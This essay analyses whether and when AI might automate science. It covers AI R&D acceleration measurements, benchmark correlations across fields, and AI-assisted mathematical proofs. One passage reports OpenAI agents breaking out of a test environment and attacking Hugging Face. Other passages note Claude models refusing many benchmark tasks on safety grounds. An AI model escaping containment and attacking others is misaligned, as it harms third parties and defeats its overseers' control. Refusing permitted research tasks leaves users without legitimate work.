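His reply is that AI would not need to automate the whole economy to this extreme degree. It might be enough for AI to develop increasingly efficient versions of four things:

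- computers
- solar panels
- mining and manufacturing robots
- space probes, which could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant

These technologies could help produce and improve one another. Robots would mine metal and make solar panels, computers and more robots. The panels would supply power, and the computers would run more AI, which would design better versions of everything on the list. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively while research in medicine and ecology continued at its old pace.

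Karnofsky gives two examples of what might follow. AI with harmful goals could gain control of dangerous amounts of energy and materials, or AI could help create "digital people", minds that run on computers. He says that to create digital people, AI would also need some way to speed up neuroscience, perhaps through virtual experiments, or some other insight into how to create such minds. So which fields are "enough" depends on the outcome, and they can include a laboratory science.

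Even the basic list involves a lot of work outside a computer. Mining robots have to work in rock and dust, and solar panels have to survive decades of weather. Spacecraft also take time to reach their destinations. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe took about two years to reach the asteroid Bennu. Better panels and chips also depend on laboratory work in chemistry and materials science.

Slow physical steps don't necessarily defeat the argument. Suppose a complete set of mines, factories, panels and computers took three years to build a second set. Output would still grow by about 26 per cent a year and would be a thousand times larger after 30 years. A step that machines couldn't do would be a more serious problem. If only people could repair the robots, for example, the number of people would limit the number of robots.

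Karnofsky expects further study to support his view that the four technologies could grow without such a bottleneck, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. He expects this partly because the list is short and partly because of his conversations with informed people. He acknowledges that these reasons are less reliable than a detailed account of what AI could automate, so his list is best treated as a hypothesis about engineering.

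### AI research as the milestone

AI companies now use an even shorter list, which contains only AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point, known as recursive self-improvement, as an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. OpenAI talks about the idea so much that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called it the company's "new AGI".

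This milestone appeals because AI research produces more capable AI, which can then do more AI research. Some economic models predict that this cycle could squeeze many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Other models do not predict this. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence that AI R&D is moving rapidly towards full automation, but says that researchers understand much less about how much this would speed up AI progress.

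Even within a single field, what AI can do, how much people use it and how fast research goes are different things. Three reports from autumn 2026 each deal mainly with one of these.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

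OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that each run for two hours add up to one. The figure measures time rather than output, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding an important improvement.

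The data on completed tasks are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. These results fit the description of an intern, though Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the results itself.

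Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

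The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposed tracking automation through a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on O\*NET, a system for classifying the work people do in ordinary jobs. So the 26 per cent is a task count for one field at one company, and forecasters could make the same kind of count for any science.

Claude's 26 per cent share of the work can't be converted directly into a speedup. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come partly from Claude's help with the work that people lead.

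Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount either, because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if every Anthropic employee worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate, for a model that seemed to make its staff four times as productive, implied that they would need to be roughly 40 times as productive to double progress. Both groups are well informed, yet their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

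METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the pace of research itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

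The main evidence is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

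Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. Still, this is the most relevant of the three measurements for judging pace, since agents could run for any number of hours without improving a model.

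Even a numerical threshold in a single field left room for argument. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But whether the figure is 1.97 or 2 is a much narrower question than whether palaeontology counts as science, and better data could settle it.

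### How much AI research says about other sciences

Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". That is a reasonable ambition for AI research, which is mostly writing code, training models and analysing the results. But some research in other fields has to be done in places like forests and hospital wards.

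OpenAI uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An ecologist's work fits the same phases, but "run" means a training run in AI research and perhaps several seasons of soil sampling in ecology. An AI could master all six phases of AI research without collecting a physical sample. Its success would be some evidence that AI can choose good questions and plan studies in other fields, but almost none that it can do fieldwork.

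The ability to choose what to do next may be the most useful one to carry over to other fields. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this ability at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched a human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. If part of that skill is general, an ecologist could benefit from it too. But the test covered Anthropic's own research, where a researcher can try again after a bad choice and may lose only some computing time, while a bad choice in ecology can waste a whole summer.

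Supporters of the AI milestone reasonably reply that better AI is an input to every other field. An automated AI researcher doesn't need medical knowledge if it can build a system that has it. The Institute for Progress lists new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. AlphaFold is a partial precedent, although biologists' experiments on protein structure have hardly sped up.

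How much a field gains from better AI depends on what else it needs. In the earlier invented example, data collection took 10 of every 100 hours in epidemiology and 50 in soil ecology. If a much better AI did all the other tasks instantly, epidemiology would go ten times as fast and soil ecology only twice as fast. To gain more, soil ecologists would need robots to do the digging, so supporters of this view would have to go back to Karnofsky's longer list, which includes physical engineering. Better AI might also reduce the number of samples an ecologist needs. Whether slow fields would hold back AI research is a separate question.

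AI research has limits of its own that faster computers don't remove. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are that they can monitor their systems. This resembles Karnofsky's example of an AI that can run an experiment but can't get permission.

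### What a named list costs

This view avoids the objection that the sciences differ too much for a single date, because it covers only a few fields. "AI will automate AI research" and "AI will automate the design of computers, solar panels, robots and space probes" are much clearer than "AI will automate science", and somebody could check them without first deciding what counts as a science.

In exchange, the forecaster has to give evidence that the fields on the list are enough, which is a claim about cause and effect. Karnofsky has sketched the case for his four technologies but hasn't shown that the loop would work. METR has found evidence of a speed-up in AI research at one company, but that doesn't show whether the speed-up will continue or spread to chemistry.

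The choice of fields also has to match the outcome someone cares about. A government worried about losing control of AI may need only the date for AI research, but a patient waiting for a cure also needs to know how many years medicine will take after that. A forecaster who says medicine will follow quickly is making a second prediction, about trials and hospitals as well as AI. Even if OpenAI builds its automated AI researcher by March 2028, the year of the cure and the year of an automated ecologist could both remain very uncertain.

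## Do AI abilities in different sciences rise together?

If AI gets better at every science at about the same rate, an automated AI researcher would be a sign that an automated chemist was close. People who expect one general ability to automate every science predict that a model that is good at chemistry will also be good at biology, while people who think the sciences have little in common expect many exceptions. People who hold the task view expect scores to depend more on the kind of work, such as data analysis, than on the discipline. The view that a few fields are enough is compatible with either result, but if abilities don't rise together, success in AI research is weak evidence about when the other sciences will follow.

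In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. Researchers now use statistical methods like his to study whether AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) also tend to do well on others.

### Finding a common factor

The method starts with a table of scores. In this invented one, six models take a test in chemistry and another in ecology.

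| Model | Year | Chemistry | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 2026 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variance, meaning the spread in scores between models. With two tests and a positive correlation r, this first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance, or 97 per cent here. It would capture 50 per cent even if the two tests were unrelated, but only about 10 per cent with ten unrelated tests. A large share is therefore stronger evidence that the tests are related when there are many of them.

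The correlation is high only because the 2026 models beat the 2024 models at everything. Within each year, the best model at chemistry is the worst at ecology, so the 97 per cent is not strong evidence for a general ability.

### The common factor in language models

Real models' scores on different benchmarks share a strong common factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance. The second put most weight on mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per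 cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calculates from 41 benchmarks, though few models have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and place every model on a single scale. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. It warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will tend to correlate, for the reason the invented table illustrates.

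Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After he subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's release date, the first component still explained 77 per cent, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. So time explains some of the common factor, but models that are unusually good for their date on one benchmark also tend to be unusually good on others.

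Krakauer also suspects that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

Model size could also produce a common factor, since larger models tend to do better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but this seems too strong, because 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. Kearns also points out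 that a single factor explained 72 per cent of the shared variance, whereas an analysis that took size into account found two factors, explaining 41 and 36 per cent. But that analysis also rescaled the scores, and rescaling alone produced almost the same split.

### One ability or many investments

Even a common factor unrelated to date or size could have two different causes, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

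Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent case. The first component explained about half of the variance in its data. A second component, which was of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

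Whether AI has one deep scientific ability or many separate ones matters most in fields that developers have little reason to train for, such as soil ecology. If there is one deep ability, AI should get better at soil ecology even if nobody trains it for that field. But if developers have to train each ability separately, progress there may have to wait until somebody collects the data and builds the training tasks.

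### Scores by scientific field

Few of the benchmarks in these analyses test a particular science, and those that do mostly ask questions with known answers. AI does very well on such questions. *ScienceArena* (2026) gave 14 recent models problems from science olympiads, and the best earned medal-level scores in several international exams, although chemistry was harder for them. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the best models beat the average of human experts on more than 2,700 chemistry questions.

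*OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems, says that tests with known answers measure prerequisites for research. A model can have these abilities and still do badly at research. *FrontierScience* (2026) used both olympiad questions and research problems that would take a scientist with a doctorate at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 77 per cent on the olympiad questions and 25 per cent on the research problems. Both sets cover physics, chemistry and biology, so the gap favours the task view, though the sets also differ in difficulty.

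Comparisons between fields are unreliable when the scores come from different models. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives a score of about 17 per cent for data analysis in biology, but the models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. If a 2026 score in chemistry were higher, the gap would reflect improvements in the models since 2024 more than differences between the two sciences.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same 28 models 1,116 questions from three laboratory sciences. The models had to interpret evidence such as spectra, microscope images and gels, and draw only conclusions that the evidence supported. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9 per cent right. The models averaged 35.6 per cent in chemistry, 34.7 in biology and 31.8 in materials science. Scores varied more between subfields, from 27.8 per cent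 in organic and polymer materials to 41.6 in organic chemistry.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can predict the results of experiments, and found no detectable difference in performance between chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In one task, the agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they gave. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, but refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 public tasks and averaged 0.431.

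Scores varied widely from task to task. All the agents predicted the electrical conductivity of battery electrolyte solutions very well, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. For the range of voltages over which such solutions stay stable, no agent scored above 0.07, and one scored −0.55. About half of the variation in single-run scores came from particular agents being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and repeated runs showed that most of this was not luck. The task's discipline explained only about 5 per cent of it, which is so little that it may have been chance.

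These two studies are evidence against the idea that each discipline needs its own kind of intelligence, at least for work that AI can do at a computer. They also suggest that even "predicting an experiment" is too broad to count as one task. The similar averages are weaker evidence because they depend on which questions people chose. Tu and colleagues selected most of their public tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by how well GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs, and this may have evened out scores across disciplines. Equal scores also don't mean that AI is equally close to replacing researchers in each field, since one field's test may resemble its real work less than another's does.

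### Rising together, years apart

Abilities can rise together and still become useful at very different times. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across several kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Time to double |
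|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | About 50 to 200 minutes | About 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a car | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Suppose that AI's time horizon doubles every four months in two sciences, but is 50 times shorter in the second than in the first. The two horizons would be perfectly correlated, yet the second would reach any given level about 23 months after the first. If the second doubled only every 20 months, as in driving, it would take more than nine years just to reach the first's starting level.

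The horizon levels are out of date. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks, which are mostly about software, can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Sciences also differ in how good AI must be before it is useful. A model whose suggestions work one time in 20 could be valuable to a chemist with a robot that tests hundreds of molecules. The same success rate would be far too low for choosing the one treatment to test in a six-year trial.

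Benchmarks probably make the fields look more alike than they are. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon. Scoring a season of fieldwork or the management of a clinical trial is expensive, so the correlations barely reflect such work.

### What would decide it

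A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time, with similar training budgets, to check whether a model's rank in one science predicts its rank in another. If it does, even for sciences that developers have ignored, that would be evidence for a general ability. If each model has its own strong and weak disciplines, the sciences are more separate than advocates of a single date think. If the task view is right, a model's rank in analysing chemical data should predict its rank in analysing biological data better than it predicts its rank in designing chemical experiments.

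Han and colleagues' published scores allow a rough version of this test. Three Claude models have to be left out because they refused some questions and the researchers marked refusals as wrong. For the other 25 models, the rank correlation between scores in molecular biology and scores in organic and polymer materials is 0.77. Qwen3.8-Max is one exception, coming fifth in molecular biology but only joint fourteenth in the materials subfield.

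A correlation of 0.77 between such different subjects suggests a general ability, but there are other possible explanations. The models differ in size and come from several generations, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1. They also had to read images in both subjects, so a model with poor vision would do badly in both regardless of its scientific knowledge. When Han and colleagues removed the images, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38.6 to 18.5 percentage points.

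Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Using unpublished results partly solves this problem. Besides their public tasks, Tu and colleagues used 16 based on unpublished experiments, and 12 of the 13 agent set-ups did better than random guessing on those 16.

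Ecologists could build a similar test from unpublished field records, for example by asking models to rank burnt plots by how quickly the plants grew back. If the models that did best in chemistry also did best on this test, without special training, that would be much better evidence for a general scientific ability than another high correlation between mathematics and coding.

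## Do results in mathematics predict progress in the laboratory sciences?

AI made its most visible scientific progress of 2026 in mathematics. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

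Whether biologists should expect similar progress depends on why AI succeeded in mathematics. If AI has become much better at reasoning, every science should benefit. But mathematicians also have a program that can check whether a proof is right, and biologists have no equivalent. If AI succeeded mostly because of that program, its success is weak evidence about research on living cells.

### Three famous problems

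The best-known results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one was solved before 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with a quantity such as the fluid's speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an unreleased AI model's proof that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours, and the Navier–Stokes work used millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said the company hadn't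 expected it to solve any.

OpenAI's proof is about a fluid pushed by an outside force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University went further with a proof that needs no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they made heavy use of AI. The two had already spent almost a year on related problems when OpenAI began. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The 88 hours therefore leave out whatever human work went into discovering that such a problem was within reach.

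The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from the public while they checked it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, explains that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

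Alpöge proved the third, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. He had worked with Claude for months rather than getting the proof from a single request, and outsiders can't yet tell how to divide the credit between them.

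Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but are still trying to understand how it works. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the argument to 13 statements that it does not prove. Rubinstein also reports that a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines by 25 November.

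### Why a proof assistant helps

A long proof is fragile. If it has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. A proof assistant removes this problem by catching each mistake when it happens, which lets an AI work in a loop:

1. **Propose.** The AI chooses a strategy and states a lemma, a smaller claim that would help to prove the theorem.
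2. **Check.** It writes a proof of the lemma in Lean, which either accepts the proof or reports where it fails.
3. **Keep.** An accepted lemma goes into a library that every agent can use.
4. **Build.** The AI uses it to prove the next lemma.
5. **Train.** Developers reward the AI for accepted proofs, so that it makes better proposals in future.

A small theorem shows how the first four steps fit together. The theorem is that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1. An agent might first propose the lemma that k(k + 1) is always divisible by 4. Lean will reject any attempted proof, because the lemma is false when k is 1. The agent might then propose that k(k + 1) is always even, which is true because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem follows,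 since 4 times an even number is divisible by 8.

Checking is fast even for an enormous proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. According to Pagel, many attempts can run in parallel, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends. Anthropic hasn't published full logs of the Riemann work, so nobody outside the company knows how many strategies failed.

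Lean doesn't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. OpenAI says its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem before another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. The agents may have learned from Lean during training, but they seem to have found the main argument without Lean checking the finished proof. However, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises their point that a successful check of an AI's translation may be no evidence for the original argument.

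OpenAI's other results also give some idea of how reliable AI is without a formal check. In October the company released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that by 12 November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Three out of roughly 400 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within weeks.

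### When the judge is a cell culture

An AI that looks for drugs to stop liver cells from scarring can propose compounds as easily as it proposes lemmas in mathematics, and it can use the results of one experiment to plan the next. The other steps in the research work much less well.

| Step | With Lean | With a cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A lemma that might help | A compound that might help |
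| Check | Often seconds or minutes, with a definite answer | Days or weeks, with an answer that may be wrong |
| Keep | An accepted lemma stays proved | A positive result may fail when somebody repeats it |
| Build | Later lemmas inherit no errors | Later experiments inherit earlier errors |
| Train | Very many cheap and reliable outcomes | Far fewer outcomes, many of them noisy |

In the laboratory sciences, an AI has no immediate check, no permanent store of settled results and no large supply of reliable outcomes to learn from. If a test takes two weeks, only 26 successive rounds fit in a year, however many copies of the AI are running. Robots can test thousands of compounds in each round, which helps a great deal when the candidates are independent, but less when the choice of the second experiment depends on the result of the first.

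Errors also build up. If a theory of scarring rests on ten findings, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. Repeating the experiments would raise that figure but take more time and cells.

A failed experiment is also harder to interpret. The compound may not work, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been unhealthy. A failed attempt in Lean is ambiguous too, because a lemma can be true even if the AI hasn't found a proof, but the AI can try again a moment later at almost no cost.

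### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on mathematics alone and checking whether it improves at anything else. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues first examined more than 20 models that developers had already tuned for reasoning. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other areas.

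The researchers then trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, in two ways, using only mathematical problems. The model often lost some of its other abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but when it learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, its gains carried over well to other tasks. This is encouraging for people who expect mathematics to help the rest of science, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on proofs that a computer can check.

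Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues found limits to the effect in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They collected 92,000 training problems with checkable answers in six areas. Models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science questions even when trained on problems from a different area. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on problems from the same area. The researchers connect this to the models' earlier training, which had included many examples from the first three areas but few from the others.

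If that explanation is right, mathematical training should help most in sciences with a large written record, so molecular biology would gain more than the study of soil fungi. Both studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may transfer more. More importantly, both studies tested science only through questions with known answers. Neither tested whether mathematical training makes a model better at choosing an experiment or making sense of a surprising result.

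### Would stricter checks lead to better discoveries?

If success in mathematics comes from having a good check, researchers in other fields might try to build stricter checks. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether that would help in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypothesis and methods before collecting the main data.

The researchers used two practical problems, scheduling factory orders and deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside stations. They ran 100 trials for each problem. In every trial, an AI model proposed 20 rules and a random generator supplied 20 more. A weak, a standard and a strict checker then each screened the same rules. For each checker, they took the passing rule with the best training score and tested it once on new data.

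The AI's rules beat the random ones on average, but stricter checking did not reliably widen the lead. In scheduling, the lead was 0.28 points with the weak checker and 0.38 with the strict one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the vehicle problem, the lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. The weak and standard checkers picked the same rule in nearly every trial.

Chen and colleagues found in a later analysis that adding the random proposals to the AI's own would have improved the scheduling result by 1.52 points. They had not preregistered this analysis, so the finding needs a separate test, but it makes sense because even the strictest checking can't yield a good idea when all 20 proposals are bad.

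The study has serious limits as a guide to laboratory science. The AI was a model with only half a billion parameters, which ran on a laptop. The checkers also differed little. In the vehicle problem, the weak checker rejected 34.8 per cent of a set of altered rules and the strict one rejected 36.1 per cent.

The design also left out most of the feedback loop that makes Lean useful. The AI produced all its proposals with feedback from the standard checker. The strict checker only screened them afterwards, and nobody trained the model on the strict checker's results. The result suggests that adding a stricter filter at the end of an automated project would help little, but the design did not test whether an AI would make better discoveries if it could learn from a better check as it worked.

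### From calculation to the bench

Theoretical physics falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences, because much of the work is calculation but most of it cannot be checked instantly, as Lean checks a proof. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues asked other physicists for research problems that would each take a leading expert about a day and whose solutions had never appeared online. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60 per cent in preliminary results that Raju presented in September. When the full set of 50 was ready some weeks later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

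Astra's actual score was even higher, at 49 out of 50. When the researchers showed it the official solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in them. So roughly a tenth of the experts' answers were wrong, and an AI found the mistakes by reasoning alone. Andreas Karch, who had written one of those answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always has a comment.

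Part of the rise from 60 to 90 per cent may reflect the switch from a preliminary set to the full one. But the final score is strong evidence that AI's reasoning extends beyond problems a proof assistant can check. It also shows how quickly a field can move once its problems are well defined. Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version, because the test had more or less reached the limit of the well-defined calculations people can do.

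Physicists also have to find out which calculations describe the world. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity he had developed over several months with Astra. Pagel includes it among the year's 13 results. Mathematicians could check whether the theory is consistent, but only measurements can show whether gravity behaves that way. Quantum effects on gravity are extremely hard to measure.

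Astra could correct professional physicists' calculations, but it could not reliably predict the results of laboratory experiments. In tests by Tu and colleagues, its rankings of likely experimental results were better than chance but far from perfect.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to particular targets, a task researchers usually give to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

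One success in nine is useful because a laboratory can make and test many proteins in the same batch. The result supports the idea that general reasoning helps in biology, although specialised models also supplied some sequences and helped choose the candidates. But eight in nine designs failed, and it took physical tests to find out which. Binding is also only an early step, since a protein that attaches to its target may still fail to treat a disease or may harm the patient.

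### The argument after the proofs

Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on an AI mathematician called Aletheia, made the hopeful case in July, before any of the three Millennium results. He called mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science", meaning that it might supply some of the general technology for checking ideas in other fields.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is one candidate for such technology. One part of the system writes a proof in ordinary language, and another checks it for flaws and sends it back for revision. In February, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. Unlike Lean, a checker that reads ordinary language could in principle also read a biology paper.

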